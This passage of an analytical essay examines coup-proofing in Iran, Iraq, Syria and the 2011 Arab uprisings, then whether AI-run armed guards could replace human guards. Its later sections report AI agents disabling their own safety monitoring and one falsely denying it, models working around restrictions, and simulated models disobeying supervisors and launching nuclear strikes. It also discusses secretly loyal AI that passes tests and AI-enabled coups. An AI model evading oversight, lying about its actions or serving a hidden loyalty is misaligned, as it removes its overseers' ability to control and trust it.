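A guard has no reason to stage a coup if the ruler keeps giving it as much as it could expect to gain from one. Suppose, for illustration, that control of the state is worth 10 to the guard's commanders, and that they would lose 3 through bloodshed and damaged legitimacy whether or not a coup succeeded. With a 40% chance of success, the expected value of a coup is 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, so a small share of power is enough to keep them content. If the guard grows until its chance is 90%, the expected value rises to 6, and the ruler must give it more than half of what it wants. No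 coup attempt takes place, so there would be nothing to record in lists like Powell and Thyne's.

Nothing suggests that the Guards threatened Ali Khamenei in this way. He seems to have given them missiles, oil and police work because he trusted them more than the Artesh or the elected governments. The effect was still similar, since each new task made it harder for any later leader to do without them.

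The war sped this up. Izadi argues that foreign attacks make politicians and the public more willing to accept soldiers in politics. In her 2024 survey of 2,667 Iranian adults, the share strongly opposed to a political role for the IRGC was 35 percentage points lower after Iran's missile attack on Israel that April than before it. Some respondents may have been afraid to answer honestly at a tense moment, but fear would have had to rise a great deal to explain so large a drop. The strikes of 2026 also killed Khamenei and the security chief Ali Larijani, two men who had kept rival factions in balance.

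Jalilvand, by contrast, thinks the war continued a trend at least two decades old. The evidence favours Jalilvand on the cause and Izadi on the timing. Khamenei was in his eighties and would have needed a successor soon anyway, and the CIA had already predicted in 1984 that the Guards would have great influence in a succession struggle.

### Failure, or the price of success?

No coup by the regular army has succeeded in Iran since 1979. A country at average risk would have a 39% chance of the same record, so it could be due to luck. The government also guarded against coups by purging the officer corps, sending the army to the frontier and planting many informers and political officers in its units. The CIA thought that the informers and political officers alone had made the army harmless by 1984. Still, the Guards made the arrests at Nojeh, and in May 1984 they put down a mutiny by an army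 unit in Shiraz that refused to leave for the front.

The system worked for the two men who built it. Khomeini ruled until he died of natural causes, and Ali Khamenei ruled until a foreign air force removed him. It left the next leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, in a weaker position, because he inherited a guard with its own revenue and with commanders who had helped to choose him. He is safer than Niger's President Bazoum, who also inherited a powerful guard, because the men around him are old allies, but he is also more indebted to them.

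Coup-proofing therefore succeeded in Iran in the narrow sense of keeping the army from power, but it was also largely responsible for the Guards' rise. Iran's leaders could have prevented some of that rise. Unlike Hafez al-Assad, they never built anything to balance their strongest guard. The Artesh was large enough for that role, but they kept it poor, closely watched and far from the capital because they still saw it as the threat. In Little's assessment, the wars of 2025 and 2026 then fell most heavily on the Artesh's warships, airfields and air defences, leaving Mojtaba Khamenei with even less to balance the Guards.

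## The price in fighting power and in facing crowds

Iran's treatment of the Artesh is one answer to the guardianship dilemma. In its standard form, the dilemma is that an army capable of defeating invaders and rebels could also carry out a coup, while a loyal army is safer for the ruler but fights worse. Rulers who mainly fear their own officers should therefore choose loyalty, and those who face a strong outside enemy should choose capability.

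McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that rulers face this dilemma so often. In their model, a ruler who knows how serious the outside threat is can always keep the army loyal by rewarding it well and limiting its ability to fight, though this sometimes makes the army less effective.

### Two kinds of disloyalty

Soldiers can also betray a threatened ruler by refusing to fight rebels or crowds. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds this option to the usual one of staging a coup.

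Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may lose little if the ruler falls. Even officers who would never stage a coup then have little reason to save him from the threats he wanted a competent army to defeat. According to Paine, this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. The exception is a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top of the regime, because then even a competent army needs the ruler's side to win.

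The earlier rule for when a unit resists illustrates this. Suppose a capable army would defeat an uprising 80% of the time, and a weak army full of the ruler's followers 50% of the time. As before, *S* is 10 and *L* is 6. The followers expect any new government to disband them (*J* = −2), so they fight if their chance of winning is above 25%. A moderate new government would keep the capable army (*J* = 8), so that army fights moderates only if its chance of winning is above 87.5%. Radicals would destroy it (*J* = −2), so it fights them if its chance is above 25%. The table gives the ruler's chance of survival.

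| | Moderate uprising | Radical uprising |
|---|---|---|
| Capable army | 0% (stands aside) | 80% (fights) |
| Weak, dependent army | 50% (fights) | 50% (fights) |

The ruler is better off with the capable army only if the uprising is radical. This condition would not apply to an army with a 90% chance of winning, because it would fight the moderates too. Paine's argument is therefore strongest for armies that are good but not overwhelming.

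Rulers who fear coups usually put controls on the regular army even when they have a presidential guard. In theory, they could avoid the dilemma by making only that small force dependent on them and leaving the rest of the army capable.

### Habits that lose battles

*Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011) examines four areas in which rulers interfere with their armies: promotion, training, command and information. Its main example of harmful interference is Iraq under Saddam Hussein. One of his generals later recalled him saying, "The army is like a pet tiger." Saddam went to war with Iran in September 1980.

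Saddam promoted officers mainly for loyalty. He raised some lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. In 1980 a division commander told him that a good officer had missed promotion only because he was not a member of the ruling Baath Party. Saddam relented after a long discussion of whether the man could be trusted.

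Saddam also restricted training. The Popular Army, the party militia he had built up as a counterweight, had 250,000 men by 1980. Most received about two months' training, mainly with small arms. Few officers in any branch trained abroad, because he feared that they would bring back communist ideas from the Soviet Union.

Saddam rotated battlefield commanders frequently, and they often waited for orders from Baghdad. He discouraged the army and air force from cooperating in case they plotted together. In 1984 Iranian troops built a 17-kilometre pontoon bridge through the marshes without interference from Iraqi aircraft. Officers hid their losses for fear of execution, and senior commanders sometimes learned more about the front from the news media than from their subordinates.

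Each of these habits makes a coup harder. Officers who have never trained together are less able to seize a capital, but also less able to combine tanks, infantry and aircraft in an attack. Powell argues that counterweights reduce fighting power further by taking resources from the regular army and making it harder for different forces to coordinate.

### Do coup-proofed armies lose more men?

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, expected coup-proofing to weaken soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units, and tested this on pairs of opposing armies. According to Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, they found that the more an attacker engaged in coup-proofing compared with the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed.

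This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond Iraq, but deaths are an imperfect measure of how well an army fights. Talmadge points out that an army can have few casualties because it is skilled or because it ran away, and many because its tactics are poor or because it refuses to give up.

The battle for Iraq's Faw peninsula shows how misleading such figures can be. In February 1986 Iran attacked across the Shatt al-Arab waterway at night and in heavy rain. Popular Army soldiers held most of the Iraqi line, and the Iranians outnumbered them locally by perhaps 20 to 1. Many fled within two days, and their commanders were slow to report the flight. Counterattacks failed, even by the Republican Guard, an elite force that an earlier president had created to protect the palace. Iran had 27,000 to 30,000 casualties and Iraq 8,000 to 10,000. Iraq therefore inflicted roughly three casualties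 for every one it suffered, but it still lost the peninsula, and it stopped the Iranian advance only with massive firepower and chemical weapons.

Iraq's second defeat that year was more directly Saddam's doing. In May he sent four divisions to seize Mehran, a thinly defended area just inside Iran. The general in command wanted to take the surrounding heights, but he needed elite troops that Saddam wanted to keep to defend Baghdad. The Iranians took the heights instead and attacked from them. The general asked for air support, but his request had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his men had retreated.

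### Saddam loosens his grip

After these defeats, Iraq's generals persuaded Saddam to let them rebuild the Republican Guard for offensive operations. It grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen by 1988. Saddam moved the army's best officers into it and began to reward initiative over family ties. The Guard left the front to retrain at every level from squad to corps, and practised attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Saddam also ended the constant rotation of officers, withdrew many political officers and let field commanders make more decisions.

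The first signs of improvement came at Basra in early 1987, where Guard units helped stop Iran's last major offensive. Between 8,000 and 15,000 Iraqis and about 50,000 Iranians died. Iraqi coordination was still poor, and in one counterattack the infantry and tanks drifted in different directions. But in the first half of 1988 Iraq launched a series of offensives and recovered nearly all the territory it had lost in the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

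Besides adopting better practices, the Guard received new equipment and the pick of the army's officers. The historian Kenneth Pollack, whom Talmadge cites, stresses how heavily scripted its exercises and operations were. Equipment alone is a poor explanation for Iraq's recovery, because Iraq had had superior weapons for years without being able to retake much ground. South Vietnam's leaders similarly gave the army's 1st Division better officers, training and command arrangements than other divisions, and in several major battles it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. It did not do so in the final collapse of 1975, which Talmadge counts as evidence against her theory.

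Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes Saddam's risky reforms to a change in how he saw the threats to his rule. By 1986 Iran seemed more dangerous to him than his own officers, which fits the standard form of the guardianship dilemma. Paine's exception may also apply, because Iran wanted to destroy the whole Baathist regime, which gave Iraq's generals their own reasons to fight. However, Paine's model concerns uprisings and rebellions rather than foreign invasions.

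Saddam still did not trust the force he had improved. He created a Special Republican Guard, drawn mainly from the original Republican Guard, to protect him in Baghdad. After the war, he removed much of the leadership that had won it.

### Who pays for a weak army?

Rulers often survive military defeats, so much of the harm falls on their soldiers and the population. Bou Nassif lists several examples in *Endgames*. Israel destroyed much of Gamal Abdel Nasser's army in 1967, but he was still president of Egypt when he died in 1970. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi stayed in power after Chad drove out his forces in 1987. A coup is more likely than a lost war to bring down an autocrat, so accepting a worse army to reduce the risk of a coup may be a sensible choice for the ruler himself.

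A ruler can also make up for some of the military weakness that coup-proofing causes. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, by Brown and colleagues, argues that such rulers seek alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraq's use of gas against Iranian infantry fits this argument, though gas could not make up for poor coordination.

Rebels are harder to deter with alliances or nuclear weapons than foreign states are. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, used data on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with considerably more civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but not when it was low. He argues that a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send his best-armed units away from the capital to fight rebels. Saddam showed the same reluctance in a war between states when he refused to release elite troops for Mehran.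 The ordinary soldiers at the front may also grow angry enough to turn on the ruler, as some did in Niger.

### Guards and crowds in 2011

Rulers build counterweights to fight soldiers, and success at that is weak evidence of how these forces will do against crowds and rebels. A guard may only have to hold a palace for a few hours during a coup, but in an uprising it may face unarmed people in many cities for weeks.

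Size alone makes it difficult for a presidential guard to control crowds in a large capital. At the Northern Irish rate of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, a capital of 5 million people would need 100,000, and a guard of 10,000 would supply only a tenth of them. The ruler therefore needs the regular army, including officers who may resent the guard.

Bou Nassif argues that counterbalancing works against coups but makes the army more likely to desert the ruler in a popular uprising, because officers unite in their dislike of the police or another favoured force. Paying off only the senior generals leaves junior officers with little to gain from the regime, though they may have to order their men to shoot protesters. In his account, rulers who recruited officers from their own sect or ethnic group could count on them at every rank.

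In 2011 mass protests spread across the Arab world. The table shows what happened in four of the countries.

| Country | Guards and favoured units | Regular army | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Republican Guard protected the palace but did not attack the crowds | Refused to shoot protesters | Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011 |
| Libya | Units led by Gaddafi's sons fought for him | Many units in the east joined the revolt | Rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011 |
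| Yemen | Republican Guard, under the president's son, stayed loyal | Split, with a leading general changing sides in March | Ali Abdullah Saleh agreed in November 2011 to step down |
| Syria | Republican Guard and Fourth Division led the repression | Many soldiers deserted, but few whole units did | Bashar al-Assad kept power until December 2024 |

Guards fought for the ruler in Libya, Yemen and Syria, as the commitment problem would predict. But only Syria's ruler held on, with help from Iran, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and later Russia. In Libya, the units led by Gaddafi's sons might have retaken the east if NATO aircraft had not attacked his forces. Loyal guards were not enough by themselves, and foreign intervention makes it hard to tell how much they contributed.

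Egypt fits Paine's model well. The protesters wanted Mubarak gone but did not threaten to abolish the army, and a council of generals took over when he resigned. Egypt also fits Bou Nassif's account of rivalry, because the interior ministry's police had grown into a large force of their own. When crowds overwhelmed the police on 28 January, the generals had little reason to rescue them.

The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that no ruler can build security forces that are ideal against both elites and crowds. Bou Nassif replies that forces who share the ruler's identity can protect him from both, citing Syria and Bahrain in 2011. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy also received Saudi troops, so neither ruler depended on his own sect alone.

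### Damascus, December 2024

Bou Nassif wrote in 2020, when Assad still seemed secure. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from north-western Syria. They took Aleppo within days, then Hama and Homs, and entered Damascus on 8 December. Assad fled to Russia. No coup had succeeded in Syria for 54 years, but the forces that had helped protect the Assads from their officers lost the capital to rebels.

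Regular soldiers abandoned their posts, and many changed into civilian clothes. The Republican Guard and the Fourth Division, which had fought for Assad since 2011, put up no serious resistance in Damascus. Years of inflation had made soldiers' pay almost worthless, and the 50% rise that Assad ordered for career soldiers on 4 December came too late to matter. His allies were also weaker, since Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah that autumn and Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine.

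In the decision rule, low pay reduces *S*, and the loss of foreign help reduces *p*. A guard with a threshold of 25% will still give up if it thinks the ruler's chance is 5%. Each city that fell with little fighting gave the next garrison more reason to think the others were giving up too, much as a rebel broadcast does during a coup.

The collapse is evidence against the idea that a radical enemy or a shared sect makes soldiers loyal. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and many of Assad's officers were Alawites with good reason to fear it. In March 2025 fighters aligned with the new government killed hundreds of Alawite civilians on the coast. But the decision rule leaves out the possibility that frightened soldiers will run away instead of fighting. Once Assad's defeat seemed certain, fear of the rebels gave his officers a reason to flee.

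## The argument that AI forces would complete coup-proofing

The guardsmen who gave up in Damascus in 2024 had their own lives to protect, and the commanders who turned on Bazoum and Bashir had their own careers. Several writers have argued that advanced AI would let a ruler replace such people with an AI guard, an armed force of machines run by AI and built to obey one ruler or a small group. No ruler is known to have one.

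### Where the argument comes from

Heather Roff made an early version of the argument in 2016 on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. Most of the debate over autonomous weapons concerned war, but she asked what authoritarian rulers might do with them at home. She started from a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which leaders stay in power by giving enough benefits to a "winning coalition" of supporters. Rulers must also keep the people who carry out their repression content. Autonomous weapons need no pay or status, so a ruler with enough of them could secure the coalition's support through fear instead of benefits.

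Roff considered the objection that rulers need large bureaucracies whatever weapons they have. She replied that every past system of repression relied on people, so we cannot infer from history how an automated one would work. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that such a system is possible. She also accepted that the population might eventually rise up against it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to coups. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can withdraw their help. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace all of these people, and could be made singularly loyal, meaning that they openly put one person or small group above the law and institutions. Davidson and his co-authors do not think AI will be this obedient by default. They expect pressure to make military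 systems follow the law, but they also expect leaders to demand obedience, and wars or emergencies to cut short the vetting of these systems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise expect that a dictator could build a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots. They add that a regime could make this loyalty last by storing a copy of a loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The loyalty of human guards is harder to pass on to a new leader. In Niger, President Bazoum inherited his predecessor's presidential guard, which overthrew him in 2023.

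The argument depends on machines that can do a guard's work and obey only the ruler. This section assumes for now that a ruler has them.

### What would change, part by part

Rulers have trouble recruiting enough people they trust. The al-Saud family was too small to fill the Saudi National Guard and had to recruit from loyal tribes. Machines have no tribe or grievances, and a ruler can buy as many as the state can afford. But people must build, program and repair them, and the ruler's relatives may lack those skills. The ruler would need fewer trusted people, but more of them would have to be engineers.

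AI forces would need fewer people, so the wage bill would shrink. Suppose a ruler spends $20 million a year on 10,000 guardsmen, or $2,000 each. If 200 technicians replaced them, the ruler could pay each one $50,000 and still have $10 million a year for machines. But the ruler would depend on whoever supplies the spare parts and ammunition. A foreign supplier could gain the kind of influence that Russia has gained over Tchiani.

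An ambitious commander is a danger because the guardsmen take orders from him. An AI guard could take its orders directly from the ruler, without a commander like Mengistu Neway or Rifaat al-Assad in between. This works only while the ruler can give orders. Haile Selassie was in Brazil when his Bodyguard rebelled, and Hafez al-Assad was in hospital when his generals turned to Rifaat. If the ruler has no deputy to command the guard when he cannot, it may get no orders during a coup, but a deputy would be another commander who could turn the guard against him.

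Human guardsmen often fight because they expect the plotters to disband them. Machines would not have this motive, so their designers would have to make them resist. Plotters would also have less reason to get rid of the machines. New rulers distrust the old ruler's guardsmen, but they could keep his machines if they gained control of them.

Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Egypt's army would not fire on the crowds in 2011, and junior officers in Khartoum protected protesters in 2019. An AI guard built only to obey would fire when ordered, and it would not desert when the ruler seemed to be losing. The ruler could still face strikes, and a regular army that sided with the strikers. Forethought argues that strikes might lose their force once AI can do the strikers' jobs, but that would require automating far more than the security forces.

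An AI guard might also avoid some of the incompetence that coup-proofing causes. Unlike Saddam Hussein with his officers, a ruler could let obedient machines train together as much as necessary and give them the best weapons. But he would still have reason to keep any human army weak, so only replacing the whole army would remove the problem.

### From loyalty to control

Under the earlier decision rule, a human unit resists a coup if the ruler's chance of survival is high enough, given what the unit stands to gain and lose. A machine that simply obeys has nothing to gain or lose, and will fight if ordered to, even when that chance is 1%. The rule therefore cannot predict what the machine will do, which depends on who can give it orders. The rule still applies to the people who can issue, change or block those orders.

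An AI guard would not wait to see who was winning, and this could affect human commanders who do. Take the example of the three garrisons, in which two are enough to win, and replace one of them with an AI guard. Suppose a commander believes that it will fight for the president with probability *r* and otherwise fall under the rebels' control. He thinks the other human commander will rebel with probability *p*. His chances of being on the winning side are

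1 − *r*(1 − *p*) if he joins the rebels, and

1 − *p*(1 − *r*) if he stays loyal.

Joining is better only if *p* is greater than *r*. In the original example, *p* was 0.6 and commanders joined the rebels. A commander who is 95% sure that the AI guard will stay loyal has a 62% chance of being on the winning side if he rebels and a 97% chance if he stays loyal. An AI guard that commanders trust to stay loyal could therefore prevent the rush to the winning side that often decides coups.

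The same formula shows how the protection could fail. If the rebels announce on air that they have taken over the AI guard's controls, and *r* falls to 0.3, commanders will join them more readily than in the original example. They would have to guess who controls the machines as well as whether their fellow commanders are loyal.

### AI that watches officers

Rulers could use AI well before they had an AI guard, at three stages that require different numbers of people. The least demanding stage is surveillance of existing officers, with human soldiers still doing any fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that governments already used AI for video surveillance and researchers were testing it for lie detection. They pointed out that better surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup. That would help a legitimate government as well as a dictator.

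Plotters are rare, so even good detection software would flag many loyal officers. Suppose 10 of 5,000 officers are plotting, and the software flags 90% of plotters and 2% of everyone else. That makes 9 plotters and about 100 innocent officers. If the ruler arrests everyone flagged, more than nine in ten of the prisoners will be innocent, and their friends will have a new grievance.

Detecting a plot also helps only if the ruler acts in time, which Kenya's President Moi failed to do in 1982. Such surveillance is the most attainable use of AI in coup-proofing, but it does not make the guard's own loyalty any more certain.

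### A few operators, many drones

At the next stage, a small number of trusted people run many armed machines. A reader commenting on Roff's post described how this might work for riot control. Remote operators could be fewer than ordinary police, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. If they worked unarmed in a few central buildings, a handful of armed loyalists could keep them obedient. The ruler would then have fewer people to keep loyal, but each would matter more. If ten operators each control a tenth of the force, five deserters take half of it out of action, whereas five deserters from a guard of 1,000 make little difference.

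The best evidence of how far this has come is from Ukraine. In December 2024 a brigade spokesperson announced the army's first ground attack by robots without infantry, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024). The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reports that the Khartiia Brigade rehearsed the attack three times and used about 30 machines, including ground robots with machine guns, exploding drones and large copters that dropped bombs. The attack took an hour or two, and infantry then moved in to hold the position.

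No Ukrainian soldiers went in with the machines, but just under 100 people took part, including planners and support staff, or about three for each machine. Each machine had its own pilot, so the attack did not yet show that a few people could control a large force.

*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by August 2026 one Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, had a single pilot controlling five bomber drones. At that ratio, the attack near Lyptsi would have needed 6 pilots instead of 30. But it would still have needed the other 70 or so people, so the total would have fallen only from about 100 to about 76. To get down to a handful of loyalists, a ruler would have to automate planning, maintenance and supply as well.

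*NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) says that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. But Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war and notes that people routinely apply it to any large Russian drone attack. Many people may still be controlling the drones in such an attack.

### A force with no human fighters

Ukraine's ground robots have spread quickly since the attack near Lyptsi. In the summer of 2025, robots carrying explosives approached a trench in the Kharkiv region with a drone overhead, and two Russian soldiers surrendered. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that unmanned systems alone had captured an enemy position for the first time. Experts told The Moscow Times that the statement was mainly a public relations move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

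The growth in missions is harder to dismiss. The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026), a New York Times report, cites defence ministry figures of 2,900 missions by armed ground robots in November 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026. Ground robots of all kinds, including those that carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, completed more than 25,000 missions in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

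The attacks have also become more ambitious, with mixed results. In February 2026 robots destroyed a school in Kupiansk that Russian troops were using as a base. The robots' operators sat in a city far from the front. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reports that dozens of planners, scouts, engineers, mechanics and signallers worked on the operation. In Operation Vivaldi, robots broke into Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that later attack.

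None of these was a force without human fighters, because people still controlled the weapons. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) found that ground robots were mostly operated remotely and did not greatly reduce the number of personnel an army needs. According to MyJoyOnline, some can move and detect the enemy by themselves, but a human operator still decides whether to open fire. One reason is that a robot might attack a civilian by mistake, so a ruler who cared less about civilians could choose to let robots fire without human approval.

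Machines can already select targets in limited conditions. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so in September 2026 using a map drawn by people. That is an important step towards an AI guard, but a guard must also tell loyal soldiers from rebels in the same uniform. Even Kenya's paramilitary police apparently failed to do this in 1982.

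Keeping the machines working takes people too. Most of Ukraine's ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, and soldiers have to go forward to replace batteries or hold captured ground. Mechanics prepare and arm the robots in workshops near the front. Robots have taken over part of the supply work, and one brigade reportedly used them to move more than 200 tonnes of goods in a month, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. But people still drive those robots remotely, and the robots need deliveries of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

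### A palace is easier to hold than a trench

Robots may be more useful for protecting a ruler than their record in Ukraine suggests. The Lowy Institute quotes an officer who said that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. A robot guarding a palace would not have to make such a journey. It would have paved ground and a charging point, and it could be connected to its operator by a cable, which cannot be jammed. It might have to hold out for only a few hours, and one robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position at the front for about 45 days.

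Defeating a coup often also means retaking a building or a base. Ground robots cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A ruler relying on robots would therefore struggle to remove rebels from a television station without destroying it. In Niamey in August 2026, exploding drones helped force the mutineers at the air base to surrender, but Russian and Nigerien troops were also fighting on the ground. Rebel soldiers may also have their own drones and jammers.

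In late 2026 a rich ruler could probably strengthen a human palace guard with remotely operated machines. Replacing the guard would require much more autonomy, and replacing the people who maintain the machines would require more still. Forethought says its argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years.

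### The ruler's own coup

A force that protects a ruler from coups could also help the ruler overturn the constitution. Powell and Thyne leave such self-coups out of their data, so a state where an AI guard had ended ordinary coups could look stable in that data even if its president had closed parliament by force.

A president who wants to use force illegally now needs soldiers who will obey the order. Suppose the plan requires three battalion commanders, and each has a 60% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all three obey is 0.6³, or about 22%. If obedient machines can do the same work, the president no longer needs the commanders.

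Forethought considers people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An ordinary gap in design could make military robots dangerous. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which comes first when the two conflict.

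The president would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The garrison example suggests that a small AI guard could do the same, because commanders who expect the machines to fight for the president have reason to stay on his side, whether he is defending the constitution or breaking it.

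## Who would control an AI guard: weak points and safeguards

An AI guard would protect a ruler only while nobody else could command it, disable it or build a hidden purpose into it. Human guards fail in similar ways, but a software fault can affect every machine at once. The evidence in this section comes from human forces, other uses of AI, and a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers.

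### Loyal to somebody else

General Medbouh held a top post in Morocco's Royal Guard while helping to organise the 1971 coup attempt. An AI system with a secret loyalty would similarly appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. An army could then buy compromised machines even if it tested them carefully.

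A secretly loyal model would only have to pass its tests, whereas a human spy must keep up the pretence for years among colleagues who may notice. Once the model had passed, its owner might install copies of it in every machine.

In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to insert secret loyalties into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. The deception that developers had trained into models was still basic and easy to discover. More capable AI would make secret loyalties easier to insert and harder to spot, but would also give investigators better tools.

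Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies will use their most advanced AI systems internally before anyone outside sees them. They warn that a company could accumulate power undetected during that time, and recommend that companies set up separate bodies to oversee internal use.

### Orders in the ruler's name

Many of the Ethiopian guardsmen who fought for Mengistu Neway in 1960 believed they were serving the emperor. Plotters who gained control of an AI guard's command system could deceive it in the same way. Plotters could also capture the ruler and force him to give the orders. A human guard who saw rebels holding the ruler might guess that he was not speaking freely. Designers could try to make machines recognise coercion too, but the machines would then have to judge when to ignore the ruler, which would make them less obedient than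 he wanted.

Alternatively, the ruler could share command among three confidants. Suppose each has a 10% chance of joining a plot, independently of the others. The table shows how the risk depends on how many of them must approve an order.

| Approvals needed | Plotters can use the guard | Plotters can keep the guard idle |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

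Requiring two approvals is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the ruler with three people to keep loyal, even though the AI guard was supposed to free him from depending on people.

### Intrusion and shared flaws

The Nojeh plotters in Iran paid two members of the IRGC's intelligence branch. Hacking an AI guard's computers would serve the same purpose and could affect far more of the force. Forethought describes how somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else might disable some military systems and seize others. Disabling the guard might be enough for plotters, since it could then no longer stop them.

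The danger is greatest if all the machines share a flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 guardsmen has a 5% chance of deserting, independently of the others. On average 50 will desert, and there is practically no chance that half of them will. Suppose instead that 1,000 machines run the same software, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets plotters disable them all. The average loss is still 50, but there is a 5% chance of losing the whole force.

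Real guardsmen follow their commanders and watch one another, so they do not decide independently. This makes the contrast smaller than it appears from the figures. Still, a commander who changes sides has to keep his men with him, and Mengistu failed to do that.

### Machines that exceed their instructions

Human guards also make mistakes, as Kenya's General Service Unit apparently did in 1982 when it attacked loyal soldiers. In 2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their developers wanted. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

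Anthropic, another American developer, reported the same month that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

These agents worked with software and websites, and a weapon with one narrow task would have fewer ways to go wrong. Neither company's report is evidence that an armed machine would turn on its owner. But a guard that worked around restrictions would be dangerous even if it was trying to protect the ruler. It might treat an order to hold fire as an obstacle to keeping the palace safe.

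*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a test closer to military use. Researchers put 12 language models in simulated crises and found that models could disobey a supervisor's commands and launch nuclear strikes. These were older models role-playing in text, so the result is weak evidence of how a purpose-built weapon would behave.

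### Dependence on a supplier

A ruler who cannot build advanced AI has to buy it, probably from abroad. The supplier could withhold repairs and updates, or its government could bar it from helping during a coup. Rulers who rely on foreign troops, as Niger's junta did in August 2026, run the same risk.

States can also distrust a supplier at home. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

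According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

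Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

### What the courts decided

The government's lawyers told the California court that it could not be sure what Claude would do, because AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like physical hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government had also claimed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery, but it backed away from this during the case. It then argued that it could not trust a company that had criticised it so publicly.

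Anthropic held that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, and it had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. She noted that, a few days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Her order permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures in that case, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm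 Anthropic* reports.

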